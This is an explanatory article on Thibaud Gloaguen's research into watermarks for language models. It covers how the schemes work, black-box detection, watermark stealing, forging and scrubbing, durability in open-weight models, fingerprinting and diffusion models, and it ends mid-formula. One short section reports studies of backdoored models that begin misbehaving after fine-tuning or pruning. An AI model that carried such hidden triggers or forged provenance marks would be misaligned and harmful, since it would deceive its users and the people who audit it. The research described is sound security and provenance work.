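# Thibaud Gloaguen: career and research on watermarks for language models

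## Education, research group and how text watermarks work

Thibaud Gloaguen is a doctoral student in computer science at ETH Zurich who works on watermarks for language models. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a text's choice of words. Readers cannot see it, but anyone with the secret key can test whether a particular model probably wrote the text. The European Union and other governments have begun to require marks on machine-written content, and Google and Anthropic both watermark text that their models write. Gloaguen's papers examine how far people can rely on these watermarks: whether outsiders can notice or forge them, whether they survive when someone modifies the model, and what conditions a detector must meet before its results can support an accusation.

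### Education and colleagues

According to Gloaguen's page at the SRI Lab (Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems), the doctorate began in May 2025 under Martin Vechev, the professor who runs the lab. Gloaguen had previously studied advanced mathematics and physics at the Lycée Stanislas in Paris (2017–2020), then applied mathematics at master's level at the École Polytechnique in Palaiseau (2020–2024). Gloaguen started an M.Sc. in Statistics at ETH Zurich in September 2023, while still enrolled at Polytechnique, and finished it in May 2025. The statistics degree is relevant to the watermark research because most of those papers rely on a hypothesis test.

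Gloaguen was in the SRI Lab before starting the doctorate. An undated list on the lab's website, *Current Thesis Students and Interns*, includes Gloaguen as a project intern. The first watermark paper, *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024), went online on 28 May 2024, a year before the doctorate began. The newest watermark paper with Gloaguen as first author, *AUTOMARK* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026), dates from September 2026 and still lists an ETH Zurich address. Gloaguen seems to have published no first-person account of why watermarks became the subject.

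The news page of Vechev's group, the SRI Lab, goes back to 2012, and for years its entries are mostly about program analysis, the automatic study of what code can do and where it can fail. The group later announced a tool for checking the robustness of neural networks and another for verifying programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Language models appear only in the more recent entries, and one of the first of these is about stealing watermarks.

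Two of Gloaguen's regular co-authors, Nikola Jovanović and Robin Staab, wrote that paper on stealing watermarks with Vechev. Both did master's theses in the SRI Lab and stayed for doctorates, according to the lab's *thesis topics* page. Jovanović was previously at Union University in Belgrade, according to the entry *Nikola Jovanovic 0001* in dblp, a computer science bibliography. Jovanović has also applied watermarks beyond chatbot text. *Ward* uses them to prove that a system that looks up documents before answering has drawn on a particular dataset. In *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to models that generate an image one token at a time. In February 2026, *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) still listed Jovanović at ETH Zurich. The group's papers of July and September 2026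 do not list Jovanović as an author, and it is unclear whether Jovanović is still at the lab.

Staab works mainly on privacy. According to Staab's own page, the doctorate began in July 2023, after two ETH degrees and a prize for the year's best master's degree in computer science. The page also lists *Beyond Memorization*, on language models that infer private facts about people, and a companion paper that uses such models to anonymise text. Staab, too, was at ETH Zurich in September 2026, as a co-author of *AUTOMARK*.

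*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) shaped much of Gloaguen's later work. It showed that an attacker could forge and remove watermarks previously considered safe by researchers for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%. Forgery, or spoofing, means producing text that the detector wrongly attributes to the model. Removal, or scrubbing, means rewording a watermarked text until the detector no longer flags it, while keeping the meaning. Spoofing is arguably worse for a provider, since an attacker can write something vile that the provider's own detector will attribute to its model.

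Gloaguen's first paper followed shortly afterwards, with the same three people as co-authors. It addressed the more basic question of whether someone without the key can detect that a model has a watermark at all. In December 2024, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) combined the two lines of work in a post on the lab's blog, *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*. They tested the group's methods on the watermark that Google uses in its Gemini app.

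### How the mark gets into a text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one at random. For example, after "The cat slept on the", the model might give "mat" a probability of 70% and "rug" 30%, and either word would fit. To add a watermark, the provider replaces the ordinary random numbers used in the draw with numbers that look random but that anyone with the secret key can recompute later.

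*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and the University of Maryland, describes the usual watermarking method in much the same way as Gloaguen's group does. The software combines the last few tokens, three for instance, with the key in a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number but always turns the same input into the same number. A generator uses that number to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the sampling step then favours tokens with high scores. After each new token, the window of recent tokens moves along by one and all the scores change.

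To detect a watermark, the holder of the key runs the same computation over the finished text, using the preceding tokens to work out each token's score, and adds up the scores. If a person wrote the text, the scores are random and the total is unremarkable, while a watermarked text has more high scores than chance would produce. Detection doesn't require the model itself, which matters because, as Gloaguen and colleagues point out in the framework paper, most practical uses assume checking at the scale of the internet.

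The length of the window is a trade-off. If an editor changes one word, the next few tokens get the wrong scores, and a longer window means that each edit affects more tokens. But with a short window, the same few tokens recur often and produce the same scores each time, so the model slightly favours the same continuations and its answers become more alike.

### Red-Green and distortion-free watermarks

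The best-known family is the Red-Green watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its scores have only two values. At each step the key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary into green tokens, which score 1, and red tokens, which score 0. The software then raises the odds of the green ones. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v and g(v) is its score, the new probability is

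q(v) = p(v) · e^(δ·g(v)) / Z

where δ sets the strength of the watermark and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Take a quarter of the vocabulary as green and δ = 2, a setting that Milis and colleagues use in some of their tests. Every green token's weight goes up by a factor of e², about 7.4. If the green tokens together had 25% of the probability before, they now have 71%.

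The watermark is weaker when the model is nearly certain of the next token. Suppose a red token has a probability of 99%. The watermark then raises the green tokens' combined probability from 1% to about 7%, so the model still almost always writes the red token. Passages that leave little choice of words, such as quotations or standard lines of code, therefore carry hardly any mark, even at a strong setting. Raising δ also makes the text worse, because it moves the choice of tokens further from the model's original probabilities.

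Distortion-free watermarks avoid that problem on average. By definition, they select each token v with exactly the probability p(v) the model assigns it, averaged over all possible keys. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the simplest version, called Gumbel-max sampling. Every token gets a score r(v) between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of r(v)^(1/p(v)).

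In the cat example, suppose "mat" gets a score of 0.5 and "rug" a score of 0.9. The result for "mat" is 0.5^(1/0.7), about 0.37, and for "rug" it is 0.9^(1/0.3), about 0.70, so the model writes "rug". With a different key the scores would differ and "mat" might win. It wins under 70% of keys, which matches the probability the model gave it. This is because −log r(v)/p(v) behaves like the waiting time on an alarm clock that rings at rate p(v), and the chance that a given clock rings first is its share of the total rate. The winning token still tends to have a high score, which makes the watermark detectable. The detector adds up −log(1 − r) over the text, which comes to about one per token in ordinary writing and more in watermarked writing.

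The name "distortion-free" slightly overstates the guarantee, which holds on average over keys. In the plain version of the scheme, a provider has just one key. With that key fixed, Gumbel-max sampling has no randomness left, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Meta's TextSeal, a later scheme, restores some variety by switching at random between two keys.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and uses in Gemini, takes another route, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. It holds a tournament among candidate tokens, in which higher-scoring tokens beat lower-scoring ones over several rounds. With scores of 0 and 1, a single round changes the probabilities to

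q(v) = p(v) · (1 + g(v) − G)

where G is the total probability of all the tokens that score 1. If G is 25%, a token with score 1 becomes 75% more likely and a token with score 0 becomes 25% less likely. Averaged over keys, g(v) and G are equal, the bracket comes to one, and the model's original probability is back. One round is a gentler push than the Red-Green example above, and the further rounds build it up. According to Milis and colleagues, the schemes that companies have put into production are of the distortion-free kind.

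### What a detection proves

Red-Green watermarks make the arithmetic of detection easy to follow. Take a text of 200 tokens and a key that makes a quarter of the vocabulary green at each step. Someone who does not know the key will hit green about a quarter of the time, so the text should have around 50 green tokens. Chance alone moves that number about, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 6.1. Now suppose the detector counts 80. The usual measure of surprise is the z-score, the distance from the expected count in standard deviations:

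z = (80 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.9

Under the normal curve, a text written without knowledge of the key has about a one in two million chance of containing at least this many green tokens. This probability is called the p-value.

The z-score also overstates the evidence a bit. The normal curve only approximates a count of this kind, and the approximation is worst far out in the tail, where a detector works. The exact binomial calculation gives about one in 450,000, which is still strong evidence, but false alarms are more than four times as frequent as the z-score suggests. Pierre Fernandez and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the z-tests of the early papers understate the false positive rate, the share of unwatermarked texts that a detector wrongly flags. Gloaguen and colleagues recount this in *AUTOMARK*, together with a second correction. If a text repeats a phrase ten times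 and the phrase happens to end on a green token, a naive detector counts ten green tokens, even though the repeats are not independent evidence. A sound detector counts each combination of context and token once.

The test is much less reliable on short texts, such as tweets. If the text had been 50 tokens long with the same 40% share of green tokens, the z-score would have been about 2.4, which happens by chance in about one in a hundred unwatermarked texts.

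Even a sound p-value does not give the probability that a person wrote the text, which also depends on what share of the texts examined came from people. If a detector wrongly flags one unwatermarked text in a thousand, a company that runs it on a million human essays will falsely accuse about a thousand writers. Finding 80 green tokens shows only that the pattern is present. A forger might have put it there, as the stealing paper demonstrated, or a writer might have asked the model to translate their own draft. A low count doesn't show that a person wrote the text either, since it could come from a model with no watermark, or someone could have removed the watermark by paraphrasing. Gloaguen and colleagues say in *AUTOMARK* that watermarks should not be the sole evidence in high-stakes decisions.

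### Main papers

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are large annual machine learning conferences. Gloaguen's page at the SRI Lab lists the venues for 2025.

- May 2024: *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, on noticing a hidden watermark. ICLR 2025.
- December 2024: *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*. Lab blog post.
- 2025: *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, on telling forged marks from genuine ones. ICML 2025.
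- 2025: Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, on models that anyone can download and modify. WMARK workshop at ICLR 2025.
- September 2025: Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*. ICLR 2026, according to the references of *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026).
- February 2026: *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, which derives most existing schemes from one optimisation problem. Preprint.
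- July 2026: Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. On the ICML 2026 website; NeurIPS 2026, according to the references of *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (2026).
- September 2026: *AUTOMARK*, in which AI agents design new watermarks. Preprint.

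## Detecting a hidden watermark and recognising a forged one

Someone with the key can test whether a text carries a watermark. Gloaguen has a paper on each of two other questions, which need different tests. An outsider without the key may want to know whether a model watermarks its answers at all. A provider whose detector has flagged a defamatory article, for example, needs to know whether its model wrote the article or someone forged the watermark.

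### Testing a model from the outside

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, by Gloaguen and colleagues, tests whether users can notice a distortion-free watermark. Researchers who designed these watermarks tended to assume that users could not, because the watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. But the probabilities are unchanged only on average over keys, so an outsider can send nearly the same prompt thousands of times and look for regularities that a single key leaves.

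The team assumed that an outsider could choose the prompt and read the answer, but could not see the model's probabilities or control its settings. They wrote one test for each of three families of watermark. In each test, the null hypothesis, or default assumption, is that the model lacks that kind of watermark. The tester rejects it when the p-value falls below 0.05, meaning that results at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if the assumption were true.

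The test for Red-Green watermarks relies on the fact that only the last few tokens determine which words are green. The tester asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 7777" with a random word from a list of four fruits. The repeated digit fills the window of recent tokens, so changing the digit changes which words are green, while changing the verb does not.

Suppose a model without a watermark picks "mangoes" 40% of the time. With a watermark of strength δ = 2, the probability rises to 83% after a digit that makes mangoes the only green fruit. It falls to 8% after a digit that makes mangoes red and the other three fruits green. The same changes appear whichever verb comes first. An ordinary model may also have odd preferences, but they shouldn't follow the digit so consistently.

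The team used ten verbs and nine digits and estimated each probability from 100 answers, for a total of about 9,000 queries. For each digit, they counted the verbs with which the fruit was unusually common and those with which it was unusually rare, and took the larger count. The test statistic is the gap between the highest and lowest of these counts across the digits. They shuffled the table of results 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large.

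Fixed-sampling watermarks don't depend on the preceding tokens. The provider keeps a long secret list of random numbers, and each answer starts at a random place in the list and works through it from there. The same prompt with the same starting place always gives the same answer, so a list with 256 starting places allows at most 256 different answers to a prompt. The tester asks for 1,000 continuations of "This is the story of", each 50 tokens long, and counts the distinct ones. The null hypothesis is that all of them differ. If the list has n entries, the expected number of distinct answers after N queries is

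n · (1 − (1 − 1/n)^N)

For 1,000 queries, that comes to about 251 with a list of 256 and about 791 with a list of 2,048.

Cache-augmented watermarks guard against this sort of repetition. The software stores the contexts it has already used, and when one comes up again it samples without the watermark. This lets an outsider compare the same model with the watermark on and off. The tester asks the model to copy out a long random string and then choose between two fruits. After the first answer the string is in the cache, so the next 75 answers show how often the model picks each fruit without the watermark. The tester then collects another 75 with the watermark on, letting the cache clear before each one. The null hypothesis is that the share of each fruit is the same in both batches. In one of the schemes, a fruit that the model would normally pick half the time comes up either always or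 never once the watermark is on.

The team ran all three tests on seven open models, with and without watermarks. The median p-value fell below 0.05 only when the model had a watermark from the family being tested for. They estimated the cost at under $3 for the Red-Green test, $0.30 for the fixed-sampling test and $0.10 for the cache test, based on OpenAI's November 2024 prices for GPT-4o.

The medians do not reflect some missed detections. On Qwen2-7B, the Red-Green test missed the watermark in two of eight settings, with median p-values of 0.117 and 0.179. On Llama 2 13B, the cache test detected the DiPmark watermark in only about 60% of runs. The false alarm rate on models without a watermark was usually at or below the expected 5%, and never above 10%.

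Once testers have detected a watermark, they can also work out its settings. Gloaguen and colleagues recovered the strength of Red-Green watermarks from the data they already had, and the window length with about 5,000 more queries. Knowing these settings helps a forger, which is one reason a provider might want to hide the watermark.

Hiding the watermark from these tests was difficult. The tests still mostly worked when the provider switched the watermark off for every second query. Switching it off at random for 5% of tokens defeated the fixed-sampling test when the secret list was long. A more promising idea was to apply the watermark only after unpredictable stretches of text, which the tester's repetitive prompts rarely contain. This weakened both the outsider's test and the provider's own detector, but it weakened the test faster. A cryptographic scheme by Miranda Christ and colleagues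 has a mathematical guarantee that outsiders cannot notice it, but in 2025 it was still too slow to be practical.

Gloaguen and colleagues also ran the tests on the commercial models GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and in the 2024 version of the paper they reported no strong evidence of a watermark in any of them. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135, for the cache test on Claude 3. These results are now out of date because all three companies have since moved to watermarking text. They also didn't prove that the models had no watermark, because a scheme built on a new principle could have escaped all three tests.

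### Telling a forged watermark from a genuine one

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) take the provider's perspective in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*. The provider has the key and a text that its detector has flagged, and wants to know where the text came from. The null hypothesis of their test is that the watermark is genuine, so a false positive means calling a genuine text a forgery.

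The test is aimed at forgers who collect many answers from the watermarked model and learn the watermark's pattern from them. The paper covers two ways of doing this. The lab's own stealing method compares how often each token follows a given context in those answers and in human writing. Distillation trains a second model on the answers until it reproduces the watermark.

The forger learns only from the samples. They have probably seen common word sequences often enough to know which tokens are green, but have to guess for rare ones. The real key determines the green tokens for rare and common sequences alike. In a forged text, green tokens should therefore be more frequent in common sequences than in rare ones.

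To measure this, the provider records the colour of each token in the text and how common that token and the few before it are in a large body of ordinary writing. This writing stands in for the forger's samples, which the provider has never seen. The test statistic S is the correlation between colour and frequency.

It would be convenient if genuine text had a correlation of zero, but it usually has a slightly negative one. Common sequences are often ones where the next word is nearly certain, and there the watermark has little room to act. The provider therefore needs a baseline for each text. Gloaguen and colleagues get one by giving the model the first 25 tokens of the suspect text and having it write its own continuation, which is certain to be genuine. If S′ is the correlation in the continuation, and n and n′ are the lengths of the two texts in tokens, the difference in standard deviations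 is roughly

z = (S − S′) / √(1/n + 1/n′)

For example, if the suspect text has a correlation of 0.10, the continuation has a correlation of −0.02, and both are 1,000 tokens long, z is about 2.7. Fewer than 1% of genuine texts would differ from their baseline by that much.

With the threshold set at 1%, the test wrongly labelled about 1% or less of genuine texts as forgeries. This false positive rate stayed low when the team mixed in up to 20% human writing or paraphrased the text, as long as the ordinary detector still flagged the result. This matters because people often edit what chatbots write, and a provider shouldn't treat an edited answer as a forgery.

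How many forgeries the test catches depends heavily on length. The table gives the share it caught at the 1% threshold.

| Forger's method | Window of preceding tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Stealing | 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Stealing | 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Distillation | 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
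| Distillation | 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The test of stealing with a window of three used a stronger watermark than the other tests, so its result doesn't show that a longer window makes forgeries easier to catch.

Three thousand tokens is over 2,000 words. The individual texts in the experiment had at most 400 tokens, so the team joined texts together to reach the longer lengths. A provider can do the same only if it has several texts and good reason to think they come from the same source. The test is weak on a single short text. In a smaller experiment with different prompts, it caught between 3% and 25% of forgeries at 200 tokens, so it would probably miss a one-paragraph forgery.

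Collecting more samples doesn't help the forger much. Nine times as much training data lowered the share of 1,000-token forgeries caught from 94% to 87%, at an even stricter threshold. The authors leave open the possibility that a forger who chose queries to fill the gaps might do better. They also have no proof that the test will work against forgery methods they haven't tried.

The test cannot be expected to catch an attacker who changes a few words of a genuine answer so that it means something else, because most of the watermark survives and the test is designed to tolerate edited text. It also cannot detect forgeries made with a leaked key, because a forger who has the key knows the watermark fully.

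### SynthID-Text on a local model

For their December 2024 post on SynthID-Text, Jovanović and colleagues used the code Google had released to run the watermark locally on open models, because they couldn't easily send the Gemini app thousands of near-identical prompts.

The Red-Green test detected SynthID-Text's watermark with a p-value close to zero. The test only requires that the preceding tokens determine which words get an advantage, as they do in SynthID-Text's tournament. SynthID-Text also has a cache, which switches the watermark off if the tester fills too long a window with repeated digits, so the tester must first work out the window's exact length. Gloaguen and his colleagues note that a provider could make detection harder by storing more in the cache, though this would make the watermark somewhat less effective.

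The lab's stealing attack forged the watermark in 4% of attempts, compared with more than 80% for earlier schemes. An attempt counted as a success if the text was well written and a detector with a false positive rate of one in a thousand identified it as watermarked. When the team added the components one by one, the success rate fell to 15% with a longer window, then to 9% with the tournament and 4% with the cache. The cache helps because it often switches the watermark off, so the forger's samples contain less of the pattern.

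With 90,000 queries instead of 30,000, the success rate went back up to 15%. Forgery therefore seems possible, though it may require many queries, especially as the team hadn't adapted the attack to SynthID-Text. The forged texts contained the traces that Gloaguen's forgery test detects, and the test caught them about as well as forgeries of older schemes. Paraphrasing removed SynthID-Text more easily than it removed the earlier watermarks.

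### Claude's watermark and the EU rules

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted by CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older systems.

Twelve days later, Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that future Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text to comply. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. In a 5 October update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI extended its marking work to text in the EU. Its scheme, textGrain, is also distortion-free, according to Milis and colleagues.

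Anthropic says that readers cannot tell a watermarked answer from an ordinary one and that the watermark doesn't affect quality. As evidence on quality, it cites internal tests, without giving figures, and two studies by Google. In one, Google watermarked part of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the other, human raters compared answers side by side and saw no difference.

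The lab's results don't contradict any of this. A reader sees one answer, and each answer in the Red-Green test was an unremarkable sentence about buying fruit. Only a tally of thousands of answers revealed the watermark. The lab also didn't measure whether SynthID-Text makes answers worse. Its study does undercut the stronger idea that nobody without the key can notice the watermark. That matters less for Claude, because Anthropic has announced the watermark. An outsider would learn more from the watermark's settings, which could help with a forgery.

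Anthropic has not published the length of the window, the number of tournament rounds or how much the cache stores, so the lab's study can't establish how Claude's watermark behaves. Such settings had large effects in the local experiments, where a longer window alone cut successful forgeries from 82% to 15%. The lab also used small models from 2023 and 2024. The implementation may differ between Claude models too. According to Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six older models may not reliably carry the watermark when a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

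In August, Anthropic promised a detection service "soon", and it is now available, but only as a private preview. The support page lists regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups as eligible, along with some companies that have to check their own output. On 20 November, Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still have no way to test a text.

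### Whether detectors could be public

Providers keep their detectors private because an attacker could use one to guide edits, changing a word, checking the score and trying again. In October 2026, Milis and colleagues argued that this reason is weaker than it seems, and measured how much a public detector would help an attacker.

The risk of forgery depends on what the detector reveals. If it gives a score for every token, attackers can forge the watermark onto human writing in up to 79% of cases. A single p-value for the whole text is nearly as dangerous, because an attacker can work out a word's score from how the p-value changes. If the detector answers only yes or no, forgery succeeds at most about 1% of the time. A yes-or-no answer does help attackers remove the watermark, because they can see when to stop, but the authors consider this a minor drawback, since rewording alone usually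 removes it.

They also propose splitting the watermark between two keys. The software assigns each token to one key or the other at random, and the provider releases a detector for the first key and keeps the second secret. In an untouched text, the two scores should be about equal. An attacker guided by the public detector raises only the public score, and the provider can see the gap.

Attackers who could see every token's public score, and who stopped before the gap became too obvious, still got up to 45% of their forgeries past both of the provider's checks. That is a good argument for releasing only yes-or-no answers. Milis and colleagues conclude that a provider could publish half of its detector at limited risk. This would let people check whether an AI agent wrote an email they received, and let platforms check text from several providers without an agreement with each.

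The split does not catch forgers who learn from samples instead of using the detector. They learn both halves of the watermark at once, so no gap appears between them. In the Meta experiments, this kind of forgery worked with a two-token window but succeeded at most 3% of the time with a three-token window. Gloaguen's forgery test was designed for this kind of attacker, so a provider with a public detector would have reason to use both the split and the test.

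## Marking open-weight and diffusion models

In the watermarks described so far, the software that draws the next token adds the mark. This works as long as the provider runs that software. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model themselves. The weights only supply the probabilities, and users choose how to draw tokens from them, so they can leave the watermark out. A provider who wants the text to carry a mark has to build it into the weights, so that the model's probabilities favour the green tokens.

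### Putting the watermark into the weights

The most common method is distillation, which Chenchen Gu and colleagues introduced for watermarks in 2024. The provider takes two copies of a model and applies an ordinary watermark to the probabilities of one, the teacher. It then trains the other, the student, to reproduce the teacher's watermarked probabilities. The student learns to favour green tokens, so it can generate watermarked text without special sampling code, and the ordinary detector works on that text.

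Providers can also edit the weights directly, which takes much less computing. GaussMark, by Adam Block and colleagues, adds random noise to some of the weights and later checks whether a text fits that noise. Unremovable, by Miranda Christ and colleagues, adds a layer at the end of the model that gives each token a small fixed advantage or disadvantage. Despite the name, this watermark is easy to remove. Prominent open models have no such layer, so users can switch it off.

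### Whether the watermark survives changes to the model

People who download a model often modify it, usually for reasons unrelated to the watermark. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen and colleagues introduced the term durability for how well a watermark stays detectable after such changes. The older requirement, robustness, concerns edits to the text. They considered forgery a minor problem for open models, because users can get the model to write harmful watermarked text without forging anything.

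They tested four kinds of modification. Quantization stores the weights less precisely, for example in 4 bits each, to save memory. Pruning sets the less important weights to zero. Merging blends the weights of several models to combine their skills, and fine-tuning trains the model further on new data.

The team watermarked Llama 2 7B, modified it, and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens with each version. The table shows the share of texts that the detector flagged at a false positive rate of 5%. At that rate, it would flag about 5% of texts even if the watermark were completely gone.

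| Change to the model | Distilled Red-Green | Distilled fixed-sampling | Unremovable | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 98% | 99% |
| 4-bit quantization | 98–99% | 77–78% | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | 76–89% | not tested | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unwatermarked original | 50% | 15% | 93% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 12% | 51% | 66% |
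| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 9% | 24% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 10% | 23% | 29% |

Quantization and pruning did little harm to the watermarks, probably because both methods are designed to keep the model's behaviour as close as possible to the original. Fine-tuning on general web text ruined every watermark within 500 steps. The merging test is harsher than most real merges, where all the models usually descend from the same watermarked release.

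The fine-tuning rows are for training that updates all the weights. LoRA, a popular method that makes a more limited update and needs less compute, weakened the watermark less. After 2,500 LoRA steps on maths, the detector still caught 99% of the distilled Red-Green texts. But these were general texts, and the watermark faded faster in texts about maths, which the model was being fine-tuned on.

Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that "no watermark is truly durable". More training makes a watermark somewhat more durable. In one experiment, they distilled the watermark into a small GPT-2 model using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector caught 63% of texts instead of 47%, at a false positive rate of 1%. After fine-tuning on maths, it caught 81% instead of 48%. It caught 91% when the model was trained on watermarked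 text from the start. That would be expensive for a large model, and the team did not know whether a large model would benefit in the same way.

In July 2026, Scharff and colleagues, with Gloaguen as second author, had more success against merging. At each training step, their method temporarily blends the student with the unwatermarked original in random proportions, then adjusts the student so that the blend also reproduces the watermark. With one common merging technique, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51, at a false positive rate of 1%. Fine-tuning on German or maths still cut detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% in that domain, and to between 28% and 40% elsewhere. Merging the two fine-tuned models restored part of the lost signal.

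*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026), a newer scheme from another group, changes only the model's last layer. It uses a limited number of prepared green lists, and the weights determine which one applies based on the meaning of the text so far. A paraphrase tends to lead to the same list, so more of the watermark survives. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi report that the detector identifies at least 99% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and that the watermark is harder to remove by fine-tuning than earlier ones.

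OpenStamp requires the provider to keep the original weights secret, because anyone who had both the original and marked weights could subtract one from the other and recover the watermark. This rules out models that are already public. Its detector compares how likely a text is under the marked and unmarked models. The typical score of unwatermarked text depends on who or what wrote it, so the score doesn't come with a valid p-value.

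### Fingerprints for models

Suppose a company releases a model under a licence that forbids commercial use, and later suspects that another firm is selling access to a modified copy. The company can send questions to the service but cannot see the model's weights. To find out whether the model derives from its own, it needs a fingerprint, a hidden behaviour that reveals that one model derives from another. A watermark serves a different purpose, which is to help trace where a particular text came from.

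Most earlier fingerprints consisted of secret questions with fixed answers. Instructional Fingerprinting trains the model to answer eight strings of random characters with another random string. The firm running the copy can filter out such odd exchanges. Scalable Fingerprinting uses up to 1,024 natural-looking questions with slightly wrong answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany. These are harder to spot, but they rely on exact answers, which ordinary modifications to the model often erase.

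In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), first titled *Robust LLM Fingerprinting via Domain-Specific Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues replaced the secret answers with a watermark that appears only in one domain. They mainly used French. During training, the model learns to reproduce a Red-Green watermark when it writes French, while a second training objective keeps its probabilities the same on everything else. An ordinary question in French gets an ordinary-looking answer in French, so the firm has nothing obvious to filter.

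To test for ownership, the company sends the model 1,000 questions in French and joins the answers, each at most 200 tokens long, into one text. It then runs the usual Red-Green test on it, with the null hypothesis that the model has no fingerprint. The team estimated the cost at about $0.20 at GPT-5 prices.

The large number of answers explains why a fingerprint can survive fine-tuning when the same kind of watermark is useless for identifying a single text. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and fine-tuning has weakened the watermark so much that only 27% of the tokens are green. For n tokens, the z-score is

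z = (0.27 − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

One answer of 200 tokens gives a z-score of about 0.7, which is no evidence. A thousand such answers together give about 21. The real test counts each repeated combination only once, but even if only a quarter of the tokens remained, the score would be about 10.

Gloaguen and colleagues tried this on three models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They tested more than 20 ordinary changes, including new instructions to the model, quantization, pruning and fine-tuning, and ran the ownership test five times for each change to each model. The test found the fingerprint every time and never found one in the original models. Both earlier methods failed in all three models after half the weights were pruned, and usually failed after fine-tuning.

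The fingerprint also survived five attacks aimed specifically at it. Fine-tuning on French conversations weakened the signal but did not remove it. A paraphrasing model that other researchers had built to strip Red-Green watermarks also failed to remove it. So did instructing the model to reply in English, because English answers to French questions still contained a weaker form of the watermark.

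The team tested how noticeable the fingerprint was by asking GPT-5 mini to pick out suspicious questions and answers. It flagged the random strings of Instructional Fingerprinting but none of the French questions and relatively few of the French answers. However, this was a search for fingerprints in general. A firm that knew the domain was French could run the black-box tests from Gloaguen's first paper. It could also refuse to answer in French, but it would then lose its French-speaking users.

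The effect on the models' abilities was small. Scores on a French benchmark fell by one to three percentage points. The biggest drop was in the smallest model's programming score, which fell from 37% to 31%. The authors attribute this to small models being easily disturbed by any further training.

A positive test also does not prove ownership. Someone could download another company's model, add their own fingerprint and claim to have made it. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore expect a legal claim to need other evidence, such as training records. They also point out that no precedent has settled whether such licences are enforceable.

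### Hidden behaviour in downloaded models

A model's maker can hide a fairly harmless fingerprint in the weights, but can also hide harmful behaviour, which Gloaguen has studied in two co-written papers. In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, later published as *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues showed that a model can appear harmless when people download it and start misbehaving once they fine-tune it, even on harmless data. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2026) showed that pruning can also trigger hidden harmful behaviour.

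People who download a model should therefore run safety tests on the version they will use, after any fine-tuning or pruning, rather than rely on a test of the original file. They should test again if they change the model later. Whether they trust the publisher also matters, because a test can only find the kinds of misbehaviour it was designed to detect.

### Watermarking diffusion language models

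Diffusion language models raise a different problem, even when the provider controls the software. Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and predicts how likely every token is for each blank. It fills in some of the blanks, updates its predictions for the rest, and repeats until the text is complete. It can fill several blanks at once and in any order, which makes it fast.

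A Red-Green watermark uses the preceding tokens to decide which tokens are green, but a diffusion model may choose the tenth token before the ninth exists. The provider could apply the watermark only where the preceding token is already in place, but it would then miss many tokens. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, Gloaguen, Staab, Jovanović and Vechev use the model's predictions for the blanks instead. In the simplest version, where only the previous token determines the colours, the new probability of a token v is roughly

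q(v) = p(v) · e^(δ·A(v)) · e^(δ·B(v)) / Z

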